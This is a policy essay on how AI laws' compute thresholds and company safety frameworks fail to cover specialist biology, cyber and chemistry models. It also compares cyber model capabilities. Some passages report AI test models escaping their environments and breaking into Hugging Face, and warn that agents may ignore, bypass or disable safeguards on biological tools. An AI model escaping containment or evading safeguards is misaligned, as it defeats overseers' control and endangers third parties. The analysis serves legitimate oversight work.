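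This fits poorly with the bill's criteria. The Under Secretary is supposed to set each threshold so that it includes the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leaves out the others, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let a developer reach a given ability with less compute, which is normally a reason to lower a compute threshold. But an Under Secretary who found a dangerous general model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could not extend the law to it. The power to revise thresholds also does not cover the three-part definition of a foundation model, so only Congress could bring a biological AI model under the law.

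The same limit applies to the bill's strongest power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a frontier model, or its release, after finding that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. The definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological and chemical weapons that is not publicly available, but the Secretary could not use this power against a protein-design tool that provided such help.

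States might not be able to fill the gap either. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning "frontier AI catastrophic-risk transparency", outside audits or incident reporting. If a state required safety tests for biological AI models, it could argue that these models are not frontier AI, but a developer could reply that the tests concern the same catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Trahan names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the clause targets, which favours the state's reading, but a court would have to decide.

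The federal government relies on voluntary reviews under President Trump's executive order of June 2026. Models are chosen for review based on their cybersecurity ability, so the reviews would not cover a protein model.

### Leading models below the threshold

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some took considerably less, and the models below 10^26 included ones that had advanced the frontier of capabilities. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that McCandlish attributed many recent gains to better algorithms rather than more compute, and expected progress to speed up as AI systems did more of the research on algorithms. AI companies usually keep such figures secret, and McCandlish acknowledged that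 publishing them would put Anthropic at some disadvantage against its competitors.

The figure is more striking because it covers both stages of training, according to a clarification from McCandlish reported in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post. Developers first train a language model to predict text, then train it further, largely by reinforcement learning, to solve problems and follow instructions. A commenter on the post guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, are above 10^26 and that several earlier Opus models are below it. If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under SB 53 and must publish a safety framework, but the law does not require a transparency report on the models below the threshold, even those that were among the best when they came out.

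Critics had predicted this. A month after SB 53 became law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that the law would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which US government testers had found much easier to hijack or jailbreak than comparable American ones. Carnegie also warned that more efficient training could put more capable and riskier models under the threshold. Anthropic's disclosure is stronger evidence because it comes from the developer and concerns models at the frontier rather than slightly behind it.

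In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. McCandlish also blamed reliance on the threshold for leaving this break-in outside regulation. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither the escape nor the break-in triggered California's law, and that OpenAI itself revealed the break-in.

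The main reason SB 53 did not cover the break-in is probably its harm requirement, not its compute threshold. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's explanation that the break-in did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That most likely refers to harm, because the statute makes a loss of control reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. Without such changes, a lower compute threshold would not have made the break-in reportable.

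### Why a fixed number ages

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. As hardware gets cheaper, more developers cross it, which Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) calls "scope creep". As methods improve, models can reach the same ability with less compute and stay below the threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^25 operations two years later. The developer of the new model would have no duties under a law written for the original. Raising the threshold deals with the first problem but makes the second worse, and it is the only adjustment the FRONTIER Act allows.

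*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a 2025 paper by Hans Gundlach, Jayson Lynch and Neil Thompson, argues that small developers will tend to catch up even without better methods, because extra compute brings diminishing returns. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute removes a tenth of a language model's avoidable error in predicting text. If a small developer's avoidable error is 1, a rival with ten times the compute has 0.9, a gap of 0.1. After both increase their compute a thousandfold, the errors are about 0.73 and 0.66. The rival still has ten times the compute, but the gap is now 0.07. A compute threshold set between the two therefore separates models that are increasingly alike.

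This is a theoretical argument about prediction error, and small differences in error can matter considerably in practice. OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that companies agree on limits based partly on prediction error, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Writing later from inside Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers prediction error an excellent research tool but an incomplete basis for a limit, in part because it does not reflect the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

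Prediction error would be an even less useful common measure for specialist models. A protein model predicts amino acids and a chatbot predicts words, so a regulator could not compare their errors directly or set one limit for both.

### Anthropic's 10^25 proposal

Anthropic supported SB 53 in 2025 and called its threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the threshold for models from large AI developers to 10^25, which is the EU's threshold for systemic risk. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently and therefore has more capable models between the two thresholds. Anthropic cannot confirm this because it does not know how much compute its rivals use.

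David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objects that a threshold of 10^25 would cover start-ups. At Heim and Koessler's prices, that much computing costs about $7 million, which many well-funded start-ups can afford. Far fewer can spend the $70 million needed to reach 10^26 on one model. The lower threshold would also cover about twice as many models as the higher one by the end of 2028, according to the projection in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*. That projection depends on outsiders' estimates of compute, which McCandlish says have been too high for Claude.

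The objection is strongest against a law with no size test. Anthropic's recommendation covers only large developers, so the new threshold would not apply to a start-up below the revenue or spending limit until it grew. If legislators instead lowered the compute threshold in SB 53 and changed nothing else, a start-up above 10^25 would have to publish transparency reports and report serious incidents, but not adopt a safety framework. These duties would burden a small company, though much less than audits or licences would.

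Safety advocates also attacked Anthropic after *Politico* published the company's leaked draft of a federal bill on 16 October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Both bills would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies, but Anthropic's draft would let the evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering cheap and undemanding audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to stop a dangerous model, and the court would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode objected that the draft did not require it to weigh the harm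 of allowing the model.

Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the language overriding state laws.

These criticisms concern how the law treats the models it covers, but one also matters for models it doesn't cover. Under the draft, Commerce could never set its own standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and states could no longer pass their own frontier laws, so stronger rules would require a new act of Congress. If a biological AI model that the law doesn't cover turned out to be dangerous, there might be no quick way to extend the law to models like it.

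The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 makes no difference to existing biological AI models. Even Evo 2 and the largest version of ESM3 used less training compute than either threshold, and neither model would count as a foundation model anyway.

### Small developers, and California's next review

Defenders of a high threshold value its narrowness, which worries critics. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* says the definition could be improved, but that the two numbers give SB 53 a clear and limited scope. A student or a small company can tell in minutes that the law does not apply to them. The article also argues that nobody yet agrees on how to define dangerous behaviour by AI, so a law that makes a few large companies disclose what they find will give legislators better information for later rules.

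This is a good reason to keep light duties on a few companies while evidence accumulates. It is a weaker reason for specialist models, because most of the companies that must disclose don't make them. Legislators will learn little about what an open protein model can do from transparency reports on chatbots, and SB 53 could operate for years without producing much evidence on whether the law should cover such a model.

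California is reviewing its law in two ways. In the first, the state's Government Operations Agency, advised by four outside experts, made recommendations on 18 November 2026. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent cases in which AI models escaped their test environments. The agency wants independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown. It also wants the state to set baseline standards "that all AI companies must follow". Read literally, that would include a start-up that sells a protein model but not a university that publishes one.

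The second is the yearly report that replaced the Attorney General's power. Under the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, the Department of Technology must deliver the first one by 1 January 2027. The department can recommend a higher or lower threshold, but only the Legislature can adopt it.

The criteria in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* favour tests based on compute. Under them, developers should if possible be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, the test should be simple, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer. A capability test does badly on the first two criteria because it needs a finished model. A test based on training data and a lower compute threshold, like the one for biological models in the revoked federal order, would do much better because a laboratory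 knows roughly what data and how much computing it plans to use.

The department must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The generality requirement is in the definition of "foundation model", which is not on that list. The department could still recommend that some frontier models need not be foundation models, and propose a separate test for biology. But if Congress passed the FRONTIER Act first, California might no longer have the power to adopt such a change.

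## 2024 to 2026: do AI companies' safety frameworks cover their own scientific models?

Some of the companies that California's SB 53 was written for also make scientific models. The law requires their safety frameworks to cover only frontier models, so Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta can decide whether to include a protein or genome model. Google DeepMind makes both Gemini, one of the leading general models, and AlphaFold, but its framework does not cover AlphaFold. The company assessed the risks of AlphaFold 3 under a separate process, but its announcement of AlphaGenome, a newer model for DNA, mentions no such assessment.

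### What Google DeepMind's framework covers

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, applies to "frontier AI models". The glossary defines these as models that are trained on a large dataset, show significant generality, can perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and have high-impact capabilities. They must also have "agentic and reasoning-based general capabilities" that come close to or exceed those of other Google models. On its website, Google DeepMind uses the term for its "most powerful foundation models".

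The first part of the definition resembles those in SB 53 and the EU AI Act, and a broad biological model might meet it. AlphaGenome makes 11 kinds of prediction about DNA, and its launch announcement, *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025), presents that range as a sign of generality. But a genome model cannot reason about everyday problems or carry out multi-step tasks, so it fails the comparison with other Google models. TxGemma, which Google tuned for drug development, can answer questions in words, but it is probably outside the framework too because it is built on Gemma 2, which is far weaker than Gemini.

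The framework allows but does not require the company to check whether models "not on the frontier" need a full assessment. The check considers a model's origin, size, type of data and scores on general benchmarks. A genome model's size and general benchmark scores would reveal little about its risks.

The framework's thresholds are also a poor fit for biological models. A model reaches the main threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors" enough help to cause additional harm on a severe scale. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for significant but not severe harm by the same actors. Both levels concern whether more people could carry out an attack, and the framework has no level for models that could increase the maximum harm an attack could cause. If the company assessed AlphaGenome under the framework, the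 model would probably fall below both levels and be treated as an acceptable risk, because an attacker with few resources could do little with it.

### AlphaFold 3: a separate assessment

AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and other molecules. Google DeepMind announced it on 8 May 2024, nine days before publishing the first version of the framework. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) describes the process the company used instead. Its responsible-development team worked with the AlphaFold team and outside experts on an Ethics and Safety Assessment of how likely and how significant the possible harms and benefits were. The company's internal Responsibility & Safety Council then reviewed the assessment. Over the course of AlphaFold's development, the company had consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology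 to national security.

The company concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other leading, readily available structure-prediction tools. Griffin and colleagues point out that AlphaFold predicts structures and does not design new proteins, and that a public database already contained many structures from viruses and other pathogens. AlphaFold's inability to design proteins is only partly reassuring, because a designer can use a structure predictor to check whether a proposed protein is likely to fold as intended.

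The comparison with existing tools has another weakness. If developers measure each new model only against those already available, many small increases can add up to a large one that no single assessment shows. The framework avoids this by defining its thresholds relative to a world without generative AI. But the company may still consider rival models when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

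Google DeepMind also used the launch to experiment with safeguards. Scientists could use most of AlphaFold 3 for free on a company server, but the company at first withheld the code, and many scientists objected. It planned to block a small number of viral protein sequences on the server while turning away as few legitimate requests as possible. Griffin and colleagues present this mainly as practice for more powerful future models. They describe the steps of the assessment and its conclusion, but give no test results that an outsider could check.

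### AlphaGenome: no published assessment

AlphaGenome takes up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how they regulate genes, including what a single mutation might change. Google DeepMind offered it to non-commercial users over the internet in June 2025 and released the weights in January 2026. Avsec and Latysheva report that training one copy took four hours, and the model card on Hugging Face gives the hardware as 256 of Google's TPU v3 chips. Each chip has a top speed of about 1.23 × 10^14 operations per second, so one copy took at most

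C ≈ 256 × 14,400 × (1.23 × 10^14) ≈ 4.5 × 10^20 FLOP.

That is about 1/220 of 10^23 FLOP. The released version learned to imitate a group of such copies. The *Nature* paper, *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, tested groups of up to 64. Training 64 copies would take about 2.9 × 10^22 FLOP before the final stage of training.

Neither the launch announcement nor the model card mentions any assessment of misuse, and the paper's discussion section discusses limits on accuracy but not security. The council may still have reviewed AlphaGenome without announcing it, since Griffin and colleagues write that it had worked closely with the company's research teams since before the first AlphaFold release in 2021.

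A safety review of AlphaGenome might have been short, because the model was trained on human and mouse DNA, so it should have learned little about viruses, and it predicts the effects of sequences rather than generating them. But the AlphaGenome paper suggests using the model to predict how sequences from generative DNA models would behave, so assessing AlphaGenome alone could miss some of its usefulness to someone designing DNA.

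To download the weights, a user logs in, fills in a form and accepts terms that forbid commercial use. The site processes requests immediately, so no one has time to verify who the user is or what they want the model for. The process is therefore not managed access in any meaningful sense.

### Isomorphic Labs' private engine

Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI* reports that Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company spun off from Google DeepMind, has kept its best model, the Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), for its own use. The company announced IsoDDE nearly two years after the less powerful AlphaFold 3. Teran reports that Isomorphic attributed the improvement to private data and unpublished methods. Keeping the engine private protects against misuse by others, but Teran warns that it also makes such a model's capabilities harder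 for outsiders to judge.

In July 2026 the two companies issued a joint statement, Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026). It describes a safety process of threat modelling, evaluations, mitigations and monitoring for "our models, like Gemini". It presents IsoDDE as a tool for designing treatments during a natural or deliberate outbreak. The phrase "like Gemini" could include IsoDDE, but the statement does not say that either company has put IsoDDE through the process, and this omission does not show that they have not.

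Applying the framework to IsoDDE would change little while the engine stays in-house. Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for models it releases to users outside Google, and relies on background checks and access restrictions to prevent misuse by its own staff. But if IsoDDE reached a dangerous capability level, the company would have to consider whether its protection against theft of the weights was adequate.

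### GPT-Rosalind and two purchases

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026. Teran describes it as the company's first frontier model for a single domain, built for biology, drug discovery and medical research. On LABBench2, a set of biology tests, it beat OpenAI's general model GPT-5.4 on six of eleven tasks, with the largest gains in designing materials for copying genes in the laboratory. It comes with a plug-in that connects Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources.

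OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind as a research preview through a trusted access programme, a form of managed access. Early partners include the drug companies Amgen and Moderna, the Allen Institute and the laboratory supplier Thermo Fisher Scientific. A company still needs to know what a model can do before deciding how strict such a programme should be.

It is unclear whether OpenAI assessed GPT-Rosalind under its own safety framework. Teran covers the model's access and performance but not its risk assessment, so that account is no evidence either way. Teran does describe biosecurity evaluations of two general models released the same month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Both companies judged that their models could meaningfully help users with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help in developing a new catastrophic weapon. Similar tests should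 work on GPT-Rosalind, which also answers questions in words, but a genome model like AlphaGenome would need different ones.

Anthropic has moved into specialist biology by buying Coefficient Bio, a start-up that uses AI for drug discovery. Anthropic already tests its general models for biological risk, and it is now responsible for what the start-up's developers build. If it extends its tests to specialist models, the testing could be better than a start-up could afford.

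Responsibility for the line of protein models that began with ESM-2 has passed from one of the largest AI companies to a start-up and then to a non-profit. Meta released ESM-2 in 2022, before any AI company had published a safety framework. Former Meta researchers then founded EvolutionaryScale, which made ESM3, and the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research non-profit, has since bought EvolutionaryScale. A safety framework binds only the company that adopts it, so even if Meta's had covered protein models, it would not have applied to EvolutionaryScale or the Biohub.

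### When a general model operates a specialist tool

An AI agent running on a general model can operate a specialist model for its user. The general model may then be covered by its developer's safety framework while the specialist model is covered by none. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, published a brief on this problem on 31 July 2026.

Many biological tools are hard to use because the user has to choose the right one, type commands, prepare the data, write scripts and interpret technical output. An agent can do much of this without any advance in biology, which lets people use existing tools they could not have run alone. The Forum cites a RAND study from June 2026 in which agents could already do the initial work of selecting and operating several biological tools. Agents could also help experts by linking tools, so that one tool generates designs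 and another predicts which are worth pursuing.

Agents may weaken the few safeguards that specialist models have. The Forum warns that an agent could help someone approximate a restricted tool from published papers, or restore abilities that the developer removed by filtering the training data. Citing RAND experiments from July 2026 on barriers built into the tools' software, it concludes that such barriers are unlikely to be enough because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them. It wants further controls in the general model and in the software around the agent, with synthesis screening in case those fail.

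Most of these risks remain forecasts. In one of the most advanced demonstrations so far, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and ran 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Experts interviewed by Teran said such laboratories could automate particular workflows but not the range of tasks a human researcher can handle. Some also saw a pause in connecting language models to outside biological tools, possibly because Anthropic and OpenAI had become more cautious.

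### Who would test the combination?

Someone could use an agent running on Gemini to operate Evo 2, the open DNA model. The Arc Institute assessed Evo 2 before releasing it, but could not have tested it with agents built later.

Google DeepMind is in a better position to test the pair. Under its framework, evaluators try to test a model with "appropriate scaffolding", meaning the extra software and tools that users are likely to add, which could include a biological tool. But the framework does not require any specific tools, and the company chooses the scenarios. Readers cannot tell from the framework whether Google DeepMind has ever tested Gemini with Evo 2.

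The timing of the tests is a further problem. Google DeepMind assesses a new frontier model before its first release outside the company, and again if a later version is substantially more capable. If another laboratory publishes a better DNA model a month after Gemini's assessment, people using the two together can do more even though Gemini has not changed, but the framework does not automatically require a new assessment. The company sets its warning levels slightly below the dangerous levels and monitors models after release. This may help, but only if it watches for new specialist tools as well as changes in its own models.

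Whoever connects Gemini to Evo 2 may be a student or a small software firm with no biosecurity staff. If the specialist model runs on another company's servers, each company sees only part of what the user is doing. The Forum notes that signs of misuse may be spread across tool requests, computer code and data access, so a system that checks one conversation at a time could miss them.

Responsibility is clearer when one company supplies both parts. Google DeepMind can test Gemini with AlphaGenome, and OpenAI can test its models with the tools that its own plug-in connects to. Fifty tools make 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so neither company could test every combination. Evaluators would have to start with a short list of dangerous outcomes and choose the tools most likely to help an agent reach them.

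The Forum recommends evaluating agents and biological tools together, and says some frontier developers "may be well-positioned" to do it. It also says that no single organisation can manage the risks alone, and calls on AI companies, tool developers, governments and researchers to work together. The Forum describes the problem sensibly, but it does not assign the work to anyone or set a deadline.

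AI News (2026) reports that Google DeepMind acknowledges that pairing Gemini with specialised biology models will make it more capable, and that the company intends to work on evaluation methods for agents over the following six to twelve months. In May 2024, Griffin and colleagues had already listed evaluating several biotechnologies together as future work.

### Are these frameworks the right instrument?

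Some biosecurity researchers doubt that methods designed for chatbots suit biological models. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* argues that risk management for biological models may be "unduly modelled" on general-purpose AI. The purpose of a biological model is usually clear before anyone builds it. EVEScape's developers, for example, set out to predict which mutations help a virus escape immunity. The paper therefore favours a review before training begins. It adds that biological models vary too much for one set of tests, and that some tests would need laboratory work with safe substitute organisms.

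Google DeepMind's thresholds support this criticism. Under them, a model useful only to experts could pass without anyone examining what experts might do with it, so just adding "and biological models" to the glossary would achieve little.

This does not mean companies should leave their specialist models untested. Pannu and colleagues argue that before deploying biological models, developers should evaluate them for the most dangerous capabilities. Jassi Pannu is an author of both papers, and the two recommendations are compatible. An early review can identify the few models that need testing, and a later test can show whether the reviewers were right. The later test matters most for broad models like Evo 2 because their dangerous capabilities are harder to foresee than those of a narrow tool. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* acknowledges this difficulty.

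The cost of testing is a serious objection for a university laboratory, but a weak one for a company that already employs biologists and security experts. AI News reports that Google DeepMind uses expert testers and randomised trials to test whether Gemini could help an attacker. The company can also afford to examine its own genome model, and it is one of the few organisations able to study how the two models work together.

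A better approach would keep the framework's procedure and change its thresholds. The company would still assess a scientific model before release and have people outside the project review the result, but it would ask what the model adds for a skilled user, with or without an agent. The AlphaFold 3 assessment came close to this in 2024, but the current framework does not require Google DeepMind to repeat it for the next biological model, or to publish the result if it does. Even a better company framework would not apply to the Arc Institute, the University of Washington or Biohub, whose open models an agent can operate just as easily.

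## 2025 and 2026: cyber and chemistry models, which never had a threshold of their own

Executive Order 14110 set a separate compute threshold for biological models. Specialist models for cybersecurity and chemistry never got one, although developers make small, capable models in both fields. The lack of a threshold has mattered less in cybersecurity so far, because the strongest hacking abilities have appeared in large general models. Chemistry is closer to biology in that its models are often tiny, and the main protection is a treaty that bans chemical weapons regardless of how they are designed.

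### Small models tuned for security work

Cisco, the networking company, released Foundation-Sec-8B with open weights in April 2025. Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, describe how they narrowed four terabytes of web pages to 25 gigabytes of text about security, then trained Meta's Llama 3.1-8B further on it. That text came to 5.1 billion tokens, so the extra training took about

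C ≈ 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (5.1 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP.

Meta had trained the original model on about 15 trillion tokens. Cisco would have needed roughly a thousand times more data than it used to reach the EU's one-third threshold and take on a provider's duties.

Foundation-Sec-8B scored 72 per cent on a test of matching descriptions of software flaws to the right categories, against 63 per cent for the model it started from and 71 per cent for a Llama model almost nine times its size. It gained about four points on a second test and nothing on two others. A later version trained to reason in steps scored 75.3 per cent on the matching test, against 71.2 per cent for OpenAI's much larger open model GPT-OSS-120B, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026). These tests measure knowledge of security, so a model could do well on them without being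 able to break into a computer system.

Cisco's next family of models looks for flaws in real code. In *Antares*, Vijay, Priyanshu and colleagues (2026) gave each model a general description of a type of flaw and read-only access to a software project known to contain one, and asked which files were at fault. The score combines the share of faulty files the model found with the share of its answers that were correct. Over 500 tasks, the 3-billion-parameter Antares scored 0.223, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.229 at its highest effort. The whole test cost less than $1 with Antares and $141 with GPT-5.5.

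Both scores are low, with each model finding on average about 22 per cent of the faulty files. Antares did very well on the smallest projects, but GPT-5.5 overtook it on those larger than 10 megabytes, which include much important software. Antares also locates flaws but does not write attacks.

The training took little compute, partly because a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, generated the reasoning for about 85 per cent of the examples in the first stage. Reinforcement learning on real projects followed. Cisco did all of this on one server with eight H100 chips. Even running non-stop at top speed for a month, that server would perform only about 2 × 10^22 operations, a fifth of the lowest threshold any government has set.

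Cisco published the two smaller versions under terms that forbid offensive use, but did not release the best one. By contrast, Kassianik and colleagues list WhiteRabbitNeo, an open family of models whose makers left out the usual refusals and tuned it for offensive work.

### Systems built around general models

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a $29.5 million contest called the AI Cyber Challenge for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The winner, Team Atlanta, found and patched real bugs in complex open-source projects. Several of its members then joined Microsoft, and Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) says the main lesson they brought was that getting professional security work out of frontier language models takes a lot of engineering. That engineering uses no training compute, so a compute threshold does not count it.

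At Microsoft they helped build MDASH, which divides the work of finding and fixing flaws among several models. In July 2026 the company replaced 80 per cent of those models with its own specialist model, which activates only 5 billion of its 137 billion parameters at a time. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), this raised the system's score on CyberGym, a large set of tasks based on real flaws, from 88.4 to 95.95 per cent. Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that the hardest work still goes to the general model GPT-5.4, and that Microsoft wanted to make scanning cheaper.

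On its own, the Microsoft specialist scored zero in all three parts of a test of its ability to write attacks. The scores may reflect refusals as well as inability, because Microsoft tested the release version, which it had trained to refuse offensive tasks.

Google had announced a similar model six days earlier. Popa and Flynn (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber*, report that the model found 55 confirmed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The general model it came from found 47, and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Google chose Opus 4.6 for such comparisons because later Claude models refused the work, so the result does not show how the specialist model compares with the best general models. The specialist model can also write attacks, and produced a reliable one against one of Google's services.

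| Specialist | Starting model | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation-Sec-8B (Cisco, 2025) | Llama 3.1-8B | Anyone |
| Antares, 350 million and 1 billion parameters (Cisco, 2026) | IBM Granite 4.0 | Anyone, under terms of use |
| Antares, 3 billion parameters (Cisco, 2026) | IBM Granite 4.0 | Cisco |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (Google, 2026) | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Governments and trusted partners |
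| MAI-Cyber-1-Flash (Microsoft, 2026) | MAI-Code-1-Flash | Approved customers |

The companies kept their most capable specialists behind some form of managed access. No compute threshold made them do so.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The most important cyber model of 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, a general language model rather than a specialist one. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and offered it only to selected companies and open-source developers so that they could repair their software first. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 turned known Firefox flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

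Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to hack. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and add that the same improvements made the model better at repairs.

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also found a large advance. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the institute's expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network, which takes a human expert 32 steps and about 20 hours to attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three. The network had no defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

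### Could small models have found the same flaws?

Within days of the announcement, the security company AISLE tested whether cheaper models could match Mythos on the flaws Anthropic had described. Fort reports in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models tested, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Only one of the eight fully explained a subtler flaw in OpenBSD.

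AISLE had made the task easier by picking out the faulty function and explaining its context. When it later showed six of the models the repaired FreeBSD code, only one reliably recognised that the flaw was gone. A model that reports a problem in almost any code will also catch the real ones. Fort acknowledges that the tests do not show small models finding and exploiting flaws by themselves, and argues that a surrounding system, of the kind AISLE sells, can make up for their weaknesses.

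*Needles and haystacks* (2026), by Semgrep, which also sells security tools, tested five models on the same two flaws, eight times each, and gave them the whole file instead of the faulty function. None found either flaw correctly, though some came close. They did much better when Semgrep showed them only the relevant function. A critic in the LessWrong discussion *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated* adds that AISLE's follow-up work rediscovered only the simpler FreeBSD flaw.

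Semgrep's result is good evidence that searching is harder than recognising. It is weaker evidence about the effect of model size, because three of the five models Semgrep tested were leading general-purpose ones, and they failed too. Semgrep's simple prompt also gave the models less chance of success than Mythos had, since Mythos could run the software and check its guesses.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* warns against confusing finding a flaw with developing an attack that uses it. Small models have come closest to large ones at finding flaws, mainly when a person or another program has narrowed the search. The gap between small and large models is much wider in public tests of writing attacks.

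### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Open general models are better at cyberattacks than small specialist models. A joint British and American assessment, published by CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre, examined Kimi K3, a model with nearly 3 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. On 41 browser flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on about 20. In the simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models, but it completed the attack once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks.

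Moonshot took more care with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning exercises, while keeping general coding skills. It said it did not want open weights to extend the frontier of cyber ability. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the released version solved 81 per cent of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws, compared with 90.5 per cent for a version trained without the cuts and 33.3 per cent for Kimi K3.

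The filtering raised the model's failure rate from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the released model was still far better at hacking than its predecessor. Leaving viral proteins out of ESM-2's training data had a stronger effect. Hacking is probably harder to separate from the rest of a model's abilities, because it depends on the same understanding of code that makes a model useful to programmers. As with the protein models, further training could undo the filtering.

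Restricting closed models therefore delays wider access to their capabilities. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites a British estimate that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

### Does the gap matter less for cyber models?

Most AI laws target large, general, expensive models, and for now those are the models with the strongest cyber abilities, although a threshold of 10^26 operations already misses some leading models. Specialist cyber models also fit under the EU AI Act more easily than protein models do, because they write text and code. Microsoft's model card gives an address for AI Act requests and links to a public summary of the training data, so the company seems to accept that the Act covers even its specialist model.

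The gap could widen as training costs fall. Antares learned from a larger model's answers, and a future specialist could learn to write attacks from a much more capable model with similarly little compute. Some defenders already want such models. Kassianik and colleagues complain that the safeguards on commercial models get in the way of security work, and a company may not want to send its private code to an outside service.

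Cyber models also lack a protection that exists in biology and chemistry, where a design is difficult to turn into a physical product. An attack program is ready to run once it is written. Carlini and colleagues describe Anthropic engineers with no security training who asked Mythos Preview for an attack in the evening and had a working one the next morning. The same model can therefore enable more people to carry out attacks and make the best attackers more dangerous. But testers can measure this ability safely on an isolated network, and defenders can use it to repair flaws before attackers exploit them.

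### Molecule generators and synthesis planners

Molecule generators are one of the two main kinds of specialist model that chemists use. They generate new structures that score well on chosen properties. Examples include MegaSyn, the software from the 2022 toxicity experiment, and REINVENT, an open generator from the drug company AstraZeneca. Newer designs build a molecule in three dimensions to fit a particular protein.

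A synthesis planner works backward from the finished molecule. It proposes a reaction that could have produced the molecule, then does the same for each ingredient of that reaction, until it reaches chemicals that a laboratory can buy. Two such planners, AstraZeneca's AiZynthFinder and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's ASKCOS, are openly available.

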